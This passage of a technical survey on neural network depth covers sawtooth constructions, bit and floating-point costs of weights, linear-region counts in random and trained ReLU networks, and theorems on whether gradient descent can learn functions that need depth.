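At depth 3, one hidden layer approximates the inner product and the next computes the sawtooth. The sum of squares is on the order of d^(5/2), and standard estimates then give the d^15 examples. In this setting, whenever depth-2 networks can learn a target from polynomially many examples, depth-3 networks can too.

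A sample size of d^15 is far from practical. For d = 10 it is a quadrillion, though Parkinson and colleagues expect that fewer examples would be enough. The guaranteed squared error of 0.0001 at depth 2 is small compared with the error of about 0.2 from always predicting 0. The target also gets steeper as d grows, and the theorem doesn't cover whether training can find the chosen network.

The exponential gap in this example holds whether weight size is measured by the sum of squares or by the path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak argue that results of this kind depend on amplification that the sum of squares does not reflect, but at a fixed depth that amplification is only polynomial. Their comparison of the two measures implies that the depth-3 network has a path norm of order d^(15/4) at most. At depth 2 the two measures agree up to a constant factor, so the path norm there must still be exponential.

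### Steepness that rescaling cannot remove

Changing the units of the input or output can hide the sawtooth's steepness. Safran uses a ratio that such changes leave alone:

RL/I,

where R is the largest distance of any input from the origin, L is the Lipschitz constant, and I is the difference between the highest and lowest outputs. For h_m on [0, 1], R and I are both 1 and L is 2^m, so the ratio is 2^m.

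Stretching the interval to [0, 2^m] reduces the slope to 1 but raises R to 2^m. Dividing the outputs by 2^m also reduces the slope to 1 but lowers I to 1/2^m. In both cases the ratio stays at 2^m, and the number of neurons doesn't change because the network only has to rescale its first-layer weights or its output step.

With one input, an exponential gap at a fixed relative error requires an exponential ratio, because one hidden layer with few neurons can approximate any function that has a small ratio. With many inputs and exact representation, the gap doesn't require an exponential ratio. Safran's distorted pyramid separates depths 4 and 3 with a ratio of at most 2d for d inputs, but his hierarchy for all adjacent depths has an exponential ratio.

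### Counting bits

Large weights take little storage, since a weight of 2^d needs only about d bits. He and Papakonstantinou (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks*, propose measuring a network's size by the total number of bits in the numerators and denominators of its weights. By this count, the weights 2, 4 and 1/2 take 3, 4 and 3 bits, and the whole sawtooth network takes 17m − 3, or 337 bits for m = 20. A single hidden layer needs more than a million neurons, each with at least two weights of at least two bits, so it takes over four million bits, and the sawtooth's saving remains when size is counted in bits.

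For other functions, counting bits removes an apparent saving. He and Papakonstantinou show that ReLU networks with on the order of 2^(n/2) neurons can compute any Boolean function of n bits, even if each neuron takes only a constant number of inputs. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all of these functions need on the order of 2^n/n gates in an ordinary circuit with the same restriction on inputs.

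The network avoids Shannon's bound by storing the function's table of outputs in its weights. For 20 input bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries, which fit in 1,024 weights of 1,024 binary digits each. The first ten input bits select a weight, and the other ten select a digit within it, which the network reaches by removing one digit at a time. When size is measured in bits, the advantage disappears, and some functions of n input bits again need a size on the order of 2^n/n.

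Yarotsky's digit method for smooth functions relies on the same exchange. In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu (2026) work out what the method gains once the bits in its parameters are counted. A method that uses b bits can represent at most 2^b functions, so its error can't be smaller than the smallest radius at which 2^b balls cover the class of target functions. For functions of d variables with r derivatives, in a root-mean-square sense, this limit is on the order of b^(−r/d). Deep ReLU networks with N parameters reach an error of N^(−2r/d), but counting the extra digits in those parameters cancels the factor of 2 in the exponent.

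Mao and Xu also give an extreme example of how uninformative a parameter count can be. The formula θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos(⌊θ_3 x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number, can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1] as closely as desired with three parameters, whose digits contain all the information about the function.

The limit on b bits applies to whole classes of functions, so it doesn't rule out a short description of a particular one, such as h_m or x². Squaring also keeps its exponential saving. The weights 1/4, 1/16 and so on need more bits with each layer, but together they take only on the order of log²(1/ε) bits, while a network of fixed depth needs a number of neurons that grows as a power of 1/ε.

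More generally, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that if a network's weights are bounded, a number of bits per weight roughly proportional to the depth is enough. This is because a rounding error can grow by a constant factor in every later layer, while each extra bit halves the original error. An exponential saving in parameters therefore remains exponential in bits if the weights are bounded and the deep network's depth is at most polynomial.

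### When the input runs out of digits

Each hat drops the leading binary digit of its input. Li (2018) proves in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that an input whose last nonzero binary digit is the n-th reaches 0 after n + 1 hats. After n − 1 hats, only the last digit is left, so the value is 0.1 in binary, or 1/2. The next hat gives 1, and the one after gives 0.

*Computing Economic Chaos* (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary computer that stores five binary digits. Starting from 0.4, the hat should alternate between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. But the computer stores 0.4 as 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, so the sequence is 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 1, 0.

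Computing the hats introduces no rounding error here. The true sawtooth h_m is also 0 at every multiple of 1/2^n once m is greater than n, because its teeth fall between the numbers that the computer can represent.

The most detailed sawtooth that a format can show is therefore about h_n, where n is the number of binary digits it keeps after the point. This table gives n for inputs between 1/2 and 1, using the formats that Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) list in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*:

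| Format | Digits n | Hats until every input is 0 | Neurons for h_n, deep | Neurons for h_n, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 12 | 22 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 24 | 25 | 48 | 16,777,216 |
| float64 | 53 | 54 | 106 | 9 × 10^15 |

Our sawtooth with 20 hats works in float32, but in float16 it outputs 0 for every input between 1/2 and 1. In the 8-bit formats, depth can save almost nothing. Floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near 0, so small inputs can pass through more hats before reaching 0. In float64, Li found that 1,000 random inputs took an average of 54.03 hats to reach 0, and the longest possible sequence takes 1,075.

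### Rounding inside the network

The hat is unusually easy to compute exactly because its output never has more digits than its input. The parabola 4x(1 − x) can double the number of digits at each step, so exact computation can require exponentially many digits. *Why ReLU?* (2026) finds a similar gap in the difficulty of training when all inputs and weights have polynomially many bits. With ReLUs, backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, takes polynomial time, and deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete. With polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, the decision problem is #P-hard, which complexity theorists believe is strictly harder.

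Most ReLU constructions suffer rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, the difference between two steep ReLUs is 1 for every representable x from z upwards, so it can be used to test whether x is at least z. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) shows that this test fails under rounding, because both ReLUs are large when x is far above z, and rounding can change or erase the difference of 1. A modified test works, and the number of parameters needed to memorise data or approximate functions stays the same up to constant factors.

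Later work considers which functions floating-point networks can represent at all. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that, with suitable activations, these networks can represent the rounded version of any real function on [−1, 1]^d. Park and colleagues show that depth 4 is enough for ReLU networks to represent every function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs over a very wide range. Their result holds for any order in which the hardware adds numbers, which matters because the order can change a rounded sum.

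The same theorem covers networks with no activation function. In exact arithmetic, such a network computes a single affine function at any depth. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the weighted sums slightly nonlinear, and the network can use this nonlinearity to represent any function. The proofs that count linear pieces assume that weighted sums are exactly affine between the points where ReLUs switch on or off, so they don't carry over directly to floating-point networks. But the theorem of Park and colleagues guarantees that a depth-4 network exists, not that it is small.

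## How many linear pieces do random and trained networks have?

A ReLU network with random weights has about one linear piece per neuron along a line through its input space, regardless of how its neurons are divided into layers. For example, three hidden layers of 32 neurons each produce about 96 pieces with random weights, but can produce 32,768 with weights chosen to create many pieces. Training changes the number, but in published experiments it has stayed far below the maximum after standard training.

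### One piece per neuron

Hanin and Rolnick proved that the expected number of bends along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For a segment of length ℓ and a network with N neurons, it is at most

2GBℓN,

where G limits the average steepness of each neuron's total as a function of the input, and B is the highest density of the distribution that supplies the biases. For ReLU networks they also proved a lower bound proportional to N.

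The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect G. With the usual initialisation, where the variance of a neuron's weights is 2 divided by its number of inputs, G depends on depth only through the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. That sum is 0.1 for ten layers of 100 neurons but 10 for the sawtooth's 20 layers of two neurons, so the result is most informative for networks that are wide compared with their depth.

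A neuron adds a bend wherever the weighted sum of its inputs crosses a level set by its bias. If that sum has a slope of about 1 or −1, it moves a total vertical distance of about 1 as the input moves one unit. On average, it then crosses a level chosen at random from a range one unit high about once. The usual initialisation keeps slopes at about the same size in every layer, so a neuron in layer 20 adds about as many bends as one in layer 1, and the layers' contributions add up instead of multiplying.

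A neuron's input can cross its threshold many times only if the input has very steep slopes or the neuron's bias is very precise. In the 20-layer sawtooth network, the input to the last switching neuron goes between 0 and 1 a total of 524,288 times, with slopes of 2^19. If we rescaled the network to reduce those slopes to 1, the waves would be less than two millionths high, and the bias would have to place the threshold within that range.

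For networks with several inputs, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the expected number of regions per unit volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where d is the number of inputs, N is the number of neurons, and T is a constant that depends on the slopes and biases. Each region is a set of inputs that activate the same neurons, so there can be slightly more regions than linear pieces. A single hidden layer of N neurons has about N^d/d! regions when N is much larger than d. Hanin and Rolnick therefore expect random deep and shallow networks of the same size to have about the same number of regions on average, though the number varies more among deep networks.

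### Adding noise to the sawtooth

Hanin and Rolnick illustrated how unusual the sawtooth's weights are by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's network. The noisy network had far fewer linear pieces. Noise moves the peaks and troughs away from 1 and 0, so the next hat no longer turns every rise into a complete rise and fall.

The paper shows this in a graph and gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how fast the pieces disappear. A small error doesn't have to stop exponential growth. Suppose every hat peaked at 0.95 instead of 1. After 20 hats, the slope would be 1.9^20 or −1.9^20 everywhere, about 376,000 in size. Each piece could rise or fall by at most 0.95, so there would still be at least 395,000 pieces, more than a third of the original number. Independent errors in every weight can remove more pieces than this, but the experiment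 doesn't show whether growth becomes linear or only a slower exponential.

### Counts during training

The theorem applies to trained networks only if slopes and bias densities stay moderate during training, which nobody has proved in general. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted pieces in fully connected networks while training them on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They followed lines that each passed through the origin and a random training image, and computed exactly where each layer's neurons split the existing pieces. They averaged the counts over six training runs with 100 lines each.

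At the start of training, the number of pieces was very close to the number of neurons. It dipped early on and then rose again, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the data). All the networks reached a test accuracy of 95 to 98%.

MNIST is an easy task, so the networks may not have needed more pieces. In the companion paper, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on tasks where more pieces should help. They first replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which the network could only memorise. The number of pieces increased only slightly as they randomised more labels.

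They then trained the same architecture for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels on random points in the plane. The formula N²/2 predicts 4,608 regions for 96 neurons. The number of regions rose with the number of points memorised, until there were too many points for training to succeed. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights didn't raise the count much. Larger initial weights gave more regions at a given accuracy, but made high accuracy harder to reach.

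### More recent counts

These 2019 experiments used small networks, as do most exact counts from 2026. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small data sets for 5,000 epochs and then counted every region inside the cube [−1, 1]^d. The table shows their counts for three arrangements of 64 neurons. The last column gives the number of regions that suitable weights can produce with three inputs, using the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues for the deeper networks.

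| Hidden layers | Trained, 3 inputs | Trained, 4 inputs | Possible, 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 neurons | 15,800 | 188,312 | 43,745 |
| 2 of 32 neurons | 12,442 | 256,653 | 5.5 million |
| 4 of 16 neurons | 10,524 | 163,502 | 1.4 billion |

The possible number of regions grows more than 30,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the number in trained networks falls by a third. Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions, but they added layers of a fixed width, which also adds neurons. Other design choices do matter at a fixed size. They counted 21,263 regions in a network with four skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and 7,026 in the same network without them.

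In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with random labels in the plane, again using three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and trained for up to 50,000 epochs. The networks started with about 1,150 regions in the square [−1, 1]². With 500 points to memorise, the number rose to 4,229. With 10,000 points, it fell to 41, and the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Folding could give this architecture more than 34 million regions.

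They also trained networks with three equal hidden layers on piecewise-linear functions of one input. The smallest networks that reliably fitted a function with 16 pieces to within 0.02 had 144 neurons. None with up to 192 neurons succeeded on functions with 24 or 32 pieces. A single hidden layer of 32 neurons can represent all of these functions exactly, so the failures came from training rather than a lack of capacity.

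For somewhat larger networks, *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions instead of counting them exactly. It estimates about 7,000 regions for a network with four layers of 128 neurons, compared with a theoretical limit of 4.4 × 10^15.

Exact counting soon becomes impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is #P-hard under all six common definitions of a linear region, which don't always give the same number. Under most of them, even approximating the number is NP-hard once a network has two hidden layers. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) bounds the maximum number of regions for transformers, the architecture of most language models, but not the typical number.

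### Training only the positions of the peaks

Gradient descent has trouble creating pieces because it chooses each step from the effect of tiny changes in the weights. If a neuron's total stays well above zero on the whole interval, a tiny change won't make it cross zero. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, avoid this problem by starting with all the pieces and keeping them during training.

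Each layer computes a hat whose peak is at an adjustable position a between 0 and 1. Composing d such layers gives 2^d linear pieces wherever the peaks are, as we saw with off-centre hats. In the first phase of training, gradient descent adjusts only the peak positions, and a formula converts them into weights, so the network always has 2^d pieces. In the second phase, gradient descent adjusts all the weights, and the network is no longer guaranteed to have 2^d pieces.

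The output is a weighted sum of the waves from all the layers, which generalises the sawtooth formula for x². Two of the four neurons in each layer compute the hat, one carries the running sum, and one carries a constant that shrinks along with the waves from layer to layer.

With arbitrary weights in the sum, the output could be as jagged as the Takagi function. Milkert and colleagues therefore require its slope to become continuous as the number of layers goes to infinity. If s_i is the weight of the i-th wave and a_i is the peak position in layer i, this requires

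s_(i+1) = s_i (1 − a_(i+1)) a_(i+2).

When every peak is at 1/2, each weight is a quarter of the one before, as in the formula for x². After scaling by these weights, the first wave's slope changes by −1 at x = 1/2, the second's by 1/2, the third's by 1/4, and so on, so the later waves gradually cancel the first wave's corner. Under the general rule, this happens at every corner, wherever the peaks are.

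Milkert and colleagues tested networks with five hidden layers of four neurons on four functions on [0, 1]. They trained each network 30 times per method, on 500 evenly spaced points for 1,000 epochs. These are the mean squared errors for standard random initialisation and for the constrained method:

| Target | Best run, standard | Best run, constrained | Average, standard | Average, constrained |
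|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10^−5 | 7.9 × 10^−8 | 0.072 | 5.3 × 10^−7 |
| x^11 | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 8.9 × 10^−7 | 0.028 | 7.9 × 10^−6 |
| Quarter of a sine wave | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 5.1 × 10^−8 | 0.115 | 2.2 × 10^−7 |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 6.8 × 10^−8 | 0.196 | 8.4 × 10^−7 |

About half the standard networks collapsed because every neuron in some layer output zero, which blocks gradient descent. These failures dominate the averages, so it is fairer to compare the best runs. In that comparison, the constrained method reduces the error by a factor of about 25 to 890.

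Part of the gain comes from the starting point alone. Networks that started with hats but skipped the constrained phase reached an error of 7.6 × 10^−7 on x³, 28 times lower than with standard initialisation. On x^11, they did barely better than the standard networks.

The method beats standard training, but not what a shallow network of the same size can represent. With 20 evenly spaced pieces, one hidden layer of 20 neurons can fit x³ with a mean squared error of about 1.0 × 10^−7 and the sine wave with about 2.6 × 10^−8. The sine error is lower than the constrained network's best. At five layers, the experiment is therefore mainly evidence that standard training places its bends poorly.

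### Beyond convex curves

The constrained network can produce only convex or concave functions of one input, and only some of those, because a few peak positions determine the whole curve. Subtracting one constrained network from another gives functions that are neither convex nor concave. On x³ − x, two constrained networks reached an error of 5.5 × 10^−7, compared with 8 × 10^−6 for a standard network of the same width and depth. Adding one constrained network for each coordinate gave a similar improvement on the cube of the distance from the origin in two dimensions.

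To handle more inputs, Milkert and colleagues use the small networks as activation functions inside a larger one, but the advantage then mostly disappears. On a data set that relates the composition of concrete to its strength, their method had a test error of 22.3, slightly worse than the 21.2 of a standard network with the same number of free parameters. It did better (30.1 against 40.8) only when both networks had to keep their four-neuron blocks separate.

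They also replaced the final, fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and retrained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Their version was ahead early in training but ended with about the same accuracy as the ordinary version. They suggest that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries, and that a large regression task would be a better test.

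### Is the number of pieces a good measure?

The 26-neuron network that approximates x² to within one millionth needs at least 354 pieces. A typical network of that size has only about 26 pieces along a line, so it can't be that accurate. The savings from sawtooths therefore depend on weights that are far from typical, even for a function as simple as x².

But having many pieces doesn't make a network useful, as the shrunken million-piece sawtooth shows. Counting pieces also doesn't measure everything depth can do, since max(0, x, y) has only three pieces but needs two hidden layers.

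The link with accuracy is weak too. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, add a penalty early in training that pushes neurons' totals towards zero on the training data, so that more neurons switch on or off near that data. On small two-dimensional data sets, this increased the number of regions and improved test accuracy for most of training. On ImageNet, where they didn't count regions, accuracy rose faster at first but ended about the same as without the penalty. The early gain also appeared in a vision transformer with smooth activations, which has no linear pieces, so the gain there must have another cause.

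*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of linear regions near the training data dropped suddenly late in training, while the network became more robust to inputs designed to fool it. Qi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu in which different training techniques produced networks with very different linear regions but similar test accuracy.

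Hanin and Rolnick concluded from their counts that depth may help more by making networks easier to optimise than by letting them express more complicated functions.

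## Can gradient descent learn the functions that need depth?

Gradient descent can't learn the sawtooth, at least under the conditions that theorists have analysed. Starting from ordinary random weights, it makes almost no progress, even in a network deep enough to compute the sawtooth exactly. Gradient descent can learn some other functions that need depth. In the proven cases, a shallow network can already approximate the function somewhat better than a constant can, and the deeper network builds on this rough approximation.

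Each step of gradient descent depends on how tiny changes in the weights would affect the average error, called the loss. If those changes barely affect the loss, the weights stay near their starting values, even if a much better solution exists elsewhere.

### Learning fractals

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, trained networks to recognise fractals. Their main example starts with a square and replaces it with four smaller rectangles, one in each corner. Repeating this on every rectangle gives 4^5 = 1,024 rectangles after five rounds. The network has to decide whether a given point in the plane lies in one of them. A deep network can fold the four copies onto one another in each round, so its size grows only linearly with the number of rounds, while the size of a fixed-depth network must grow exponentially.

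Half of the points lie in the fractal and half outside it. A rough outline of the fractal is enough to reject a point in the gap between the four largest rectangles, but rejecting a point in one of the smallest gaps requires the full detail. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz kept each fractal fixed and tried six mixtures of outside points. In the coarsest mixture, the outside points come equally from all five levels of gaps, and in the finer ones more of them come from the small gaps.

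The networks had one to five hidden layers of 10 to 400 neurons. Each trained on 50,000 points for a million steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The table gives the best accuracy across all widths on 5,000 test points for the coarsest mixture. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fractal | Copies per round | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
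| Cantor set in the plane | 4 | 74% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 76% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Vicsek fractal | 5 | 68% | 76% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

Here depth clearly helps, and a single hidden layer already does much better than guessing. With finer mixtures, even five hidden layers do much worse on three of the four fractals:

| Fractal | Coarsest mixture | Third mixture | Finest mixture |
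|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Cantor set in the plane | 99% | 91% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 90% | 72% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 86% | 65% | 59% |

The Sierpinski triangle may be an exception because it is simpler. After five rounds it has 3^5 = 243 parts, while the pentaflake and the Vicsek fractal each have 5^5 = 3,125.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz report results for the finer mixtures only for networks with five hidden layers, so the link to shallow networks comes from their theory. A network that has learned only the outline of a fractal rejects the points in the large gaps and accepts everything else. If nearly all the outside points lie in the smallest gaps, its accuracy is close to 50%. For fractals on a line, they prove that a shallow network of moderate width can't do much better.

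### When the gradient is exactly zero

Their theorem about training concerns the ordinary Cantor set, which starts as the interval from 0 to 1 and loses the middle third of every remaining interval in each round. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain, each 1/3^n long. Their total length, (2/3)^n, soon becomes so small that all the neurons of a random network very probably switch on or off at points outside these intervals. The network is then affine on each interval, and so is the effect of a tiny change in any weight.

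Suppose all the outside points lie in the gaps opened by the last round. Just before that round, each remaining interval contained equal shares of inside and outside points, with the same average position, so an affine function has the same average over both groups. If changing a weight raises the output for the inside points, it raises the output equally for the outside points, where it should be lower. The two effects cancel, so the gradient is zero and the network labels half the points wrongly.

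The guarantee needs a very fine fractal. For a network of depth 10 with 100 neurons per layer, the formula requires 45 rounds of construction for 99% certainty. The intervals are then about 3 × 10^−22 long, too short for ordinary 64-bit numbers to resolve over most of the range from 0 to 1. In the experiments, training was already failing on fractals built with five rounds.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training of deep networks will fail on any data where shallow networks do hardly better than chance.

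### A fast oscillation has no slope to follow

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). Each input x has a label y, either 1 or −1, and the network outputs N(x). They use the hinge loss, which is the average of max(0, 1 − y·N(x)). A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1.

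Suppose a sequence of targets gets harder as a number n grows, and no ReLU network with two hidden layers can get its loss on them noticeably below 1, even if its width grows faster than any polynomial in n. Then gradient descent on a network of any depth, starting from standard random weights, hardly reduces the loss in any number of steps polynomial in n.

Telgarsky's function is such a target. Its labels alternate between 1 and −1 on 2^n equal intervals of the first input. Thresholding the sawtooth h_n at 1/2 gives the same labels, shifted by half an interval. A network with about n layers can compute the labels, but by Telgarsky's counting argument, a small shallow network does barely better than a constant.

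The label is also the n-th binary digit of the first input. For a random number between 0 and 1, the first n − 1 digits contain no information about the n-th. A smooth function of the input depends mainly on the early digits, so it can hardly predict the label.

With one input, we can calculate how little it predicts. While the network's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the loss is the average of 1 − y·N(x). Its gradient with respect to a weight is therefore minus the average of y·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which N(x) changes with that weight. Suppose that g is a smooth function of x with slope at most L. Two neighbouring intervals have opposite labels, so their contributions cancel except for the small change in g between them. Adding up what remains over all the pairs gives

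|average of y·g(x)| ≤ L/2^(n+1).

If L = 1, the gradient at n = 20 is at most about 5 × 10^−7, and each additional digit halves that bound. At n = 40, a million steps with a learning rate of 1 would move a weight by less than 10^−6. Since the weights barely move, the network stays smooth and the next gradient is just as small.

For general targets, Malach and colleagues use shallow networks in place of this calculation. A wide network with two hidden layers can approximate any smooth function, including g. If g had a noticeable correlation with the labels, a small multiple of that network would have a loss noticeably below 1, and we assumed that no such network exists. After T + 1 steps, the loss has therefore fallen by at most

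21 L²C² max(1, η²) √(dp) T²/α.

Here η is the learning rate, d is the number of inputs, p is the number of weights and C is the largest absolute value of the target. L is now an upper bound on several slopes of the network near its starting weights. The wide two-hidden-layer networks can lower the loss by at most 1/α, where α grows faster than any polynomial in n.

The bound is loose. With one input, 10,000 weights, a million steps and L, C and η all equal to 1, it becomes informative for the alternating labels only when n is above about 150. The direct calculation shows that the gradient is already tiny at much smaller n.

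### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem assumes that

- the inputs are uniform on the unit cube, and each step uses the exact average gradient over all of them
- the network starts from standard random weights, such as Xavier initialisation, which scales them to the width of each layer
- the number of weights, the number of steps and the learning rate are at most polynomial in n
- the activation function is differentiable, which excludes the ReLU
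- the loss is the hinge loss.

Malach and colleagues expect the result to extend to ReLUs. The piece counts for random networks also suggest this, because these networks have only about one bend per neuron along a line. So g has few jumps, and the labels still cancel almost everywhere between them.

Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of examples, which adds noise. At n = 20, distinguishing a gradient of 5 × 10^−7 from the noise would take about four trillion examples. But noise also makes a general impossibility proof much harder. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that networks trained on one example at a time can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm. Ruling out success in that setting would therefore require unproven assumptions, like those behind cryptography.

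Rescaling every gradient to a fixed length would prevent the steps from becoming tiny. Malach and colleagues reply that the gradient is so small that a computer with finite precision would treat it as zero. This argument is convincing for large n but not for n = 20. A different starting point could also help. The method of Milkert and colleagues starts with a hat in every layer, so the theorem does not apply to it.

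A second theorem drops the smoothness assumption and covers statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. An efficient algorithm of this kind can do slightly better than chance on a class of targets if and only if weighted sums of some fixed, polynomial-size set of features can. Neither can do even slightly better than chance on parities of an unknown subset of the input bits.

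The separation of Safran, Reichman and Valiant is based on the inner product mod 2. In a variant of this function, only a secret subset of the bit pairs counts. A depth-3 network of polynomial size can compute the variant for any subset, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn it. The subset must be secret because an algorithm could have a single known function built in.

These theorems don't apply to the radial target of Eldan and Shamir or the sine target of Daniely, because small depth-2 networks seem able to approximate both slightly better than a constant function can. In 2021 nobody knew whether gradient descent could learn these targets to arbitrary accuracy.

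### Learning the distance from the origin

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, call results like Telgarsky's "too strong", because the property that prevents shallow networks from approximating the target functions also prevents training from learning them. They chose a function that is easier to learn, the indicator of a ball, which is 1 if the input lies within distance λ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with λ between 1 and 2.

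Safran and Lee's network has one hidden layer of S-shaped neurons with fixed random weights. Gradient descent trains only the output neuron, which clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. The output is therefore exactly right whenever the sum is at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside. An ordinary depth-2 network doesn't clip its sum, so the sum itself must be close to 1 inside the ball and close to 0 outside. Safran and Lee point out that their network is not strictly of depth 3, since no weights follow the second nonlinearity.

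On a heavy-tailed distribution like Eldan and Shamir's, a depth-2 network has a squared error of at least a constant divided by d^4 unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs d. With the cut-off, gradient descent reaches any squared error ε using polynomially many neurons, examples and steps. It uses on the order of r³ log²(r) examples, where r is the width.

The guarantee has no practical value as it stands, because it requires a width of at least 12,000^4, about 2 × 10^16 neurons, and therefore more than 10^52 examples. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce these constants.

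They also prove a gap on bounded data, where each input is the sum of two random unit vectors. Standard gradient descent on a depth-2 network either keeps a squared error above 1/400 or takes time exponential in the smaller of 1/√ε and d. For a fixed error, the required time may therefore be only polynomial in d, though with a large exponent.

Since the hidden layer isn't trained, this result is little evidence of how gradient descent trains several layers at once. Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) train both hidden layers in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*. Their target is ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), a cone that has height 1 at the origin and falls to 0 at distance 1. Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved in 2019 that depth-2 networks of polynomial width can't approximate this function to within an error on the order of 1/d^6 on a heavy-tailed distribution.

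The first hidden layer of their network produces a single number F(x), the average of ‖w‖ReLU(⟨w, x⟩) over its neurons' weight vectors w. If these vectors point in random directions, F(x) is close to a multiple of ‖x‖ before training starts. The second hidden layer then only has to learn a function of one number.

Ren and colleagues show that small errors in the first layer do not grow exponentially during training. Their proof splits the loss into two parts. One is the loss that would remain if F(x) were an exact multiple of ‖x‖, and the other measures how far F(x) is from such a multiple. The gradients of the two parts hardly interfere, so training improves both layers at once. Polynomially many neurons and polynomial training time are enough to reach any required accuracy. The proof limits the size of the gradients and uses exact averages over all inputs, so it doesn't establish how many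 training examples are needed.

### Fewer examples with an extra layer

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, compare the number of examples that networks of different depths need. Their inputs are d independent normal variables, and their main example computes its output in three stages:

1. It takes √d weighted sums of the inputs.
2. It applies a fixed cubic polynomial to each sum and adds up the results with random weights, giving a single number h.
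3. It outputs tanh(h), where tanh is an S-shaped function.

A network with two hidden layers can learn these stages in order. The first stage has √d sums with d weights each, or d^1.5 weights in total, so it takes about d^1.5 examples to learn. The network can then work with these √d sums instead of the d original variables. The second stage is a cubic polynomial in the sums, which has on the order of d^1.5 coefficients, so it also takes about d^1.5 examples. The last stage is a function of one number and needs very few examples.

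A network with one hidden layer can also find the weighted sums, but it can't form h as an intermediate result. It has to fit tanh(h) as a polynomial in √d variables, and the terms that make tanh curve have degree 6 or more. A kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features, doesn't even find the first-stage sums. These are the orders of magnitude, without constants:

| Learner | What it learns | Examples | For d = 10,000 |
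|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Quadratic part | d² | 10^8 |
| Kernel method | Cubic part as well | d³ | 10^12 |
| One hidden layer | Quadratic and cubic parts | d^1.5 | 10^6 |
| One hidden layer | Next terms, of degree 6 | d³ | 10^12 |
| Two hidden layers | The whole function | d^1.5 | 10^6 |

The proof for two hidden layers requires a special training procedure in which the first layer trains alone on fresh examples, the second takes one large, specially scaled gradient step, and a standard regression fits the output weights. The figures for one hidden layer come from a heuristic argument, so the gap between one and two hidden layers has not been proved. In simulations, training all layers at once, as is ordinarily done, worked about as well as training them in turn. Both methods began to learn near d^1.5 examples and ended with a lower error than the best possible for one hidden layer.

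*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies targets whose first stage is already nonlinear. The target computes d^ε quadratic functions of d inputs, for some exponent ε, then a quadratic function of those. The whole target has degree 4, so a kernel method needs on the order of d^4 examples. Learning the two stages separately should take about d^(2+ε). With 100 inputs and ten intermediate features (ε = 1/2), this reduces the number of examples from 100 million to 100,000, again ignoring constants.

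Their method doesn't use gradient descent. It multiplies each example's label by a matrix built from products of quadratic features of the input, then averages the results over the examples. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value should reveal the intermediate features. A second, much smaller matrix then combines those features, and this step needs only about d^(2ε) examples.

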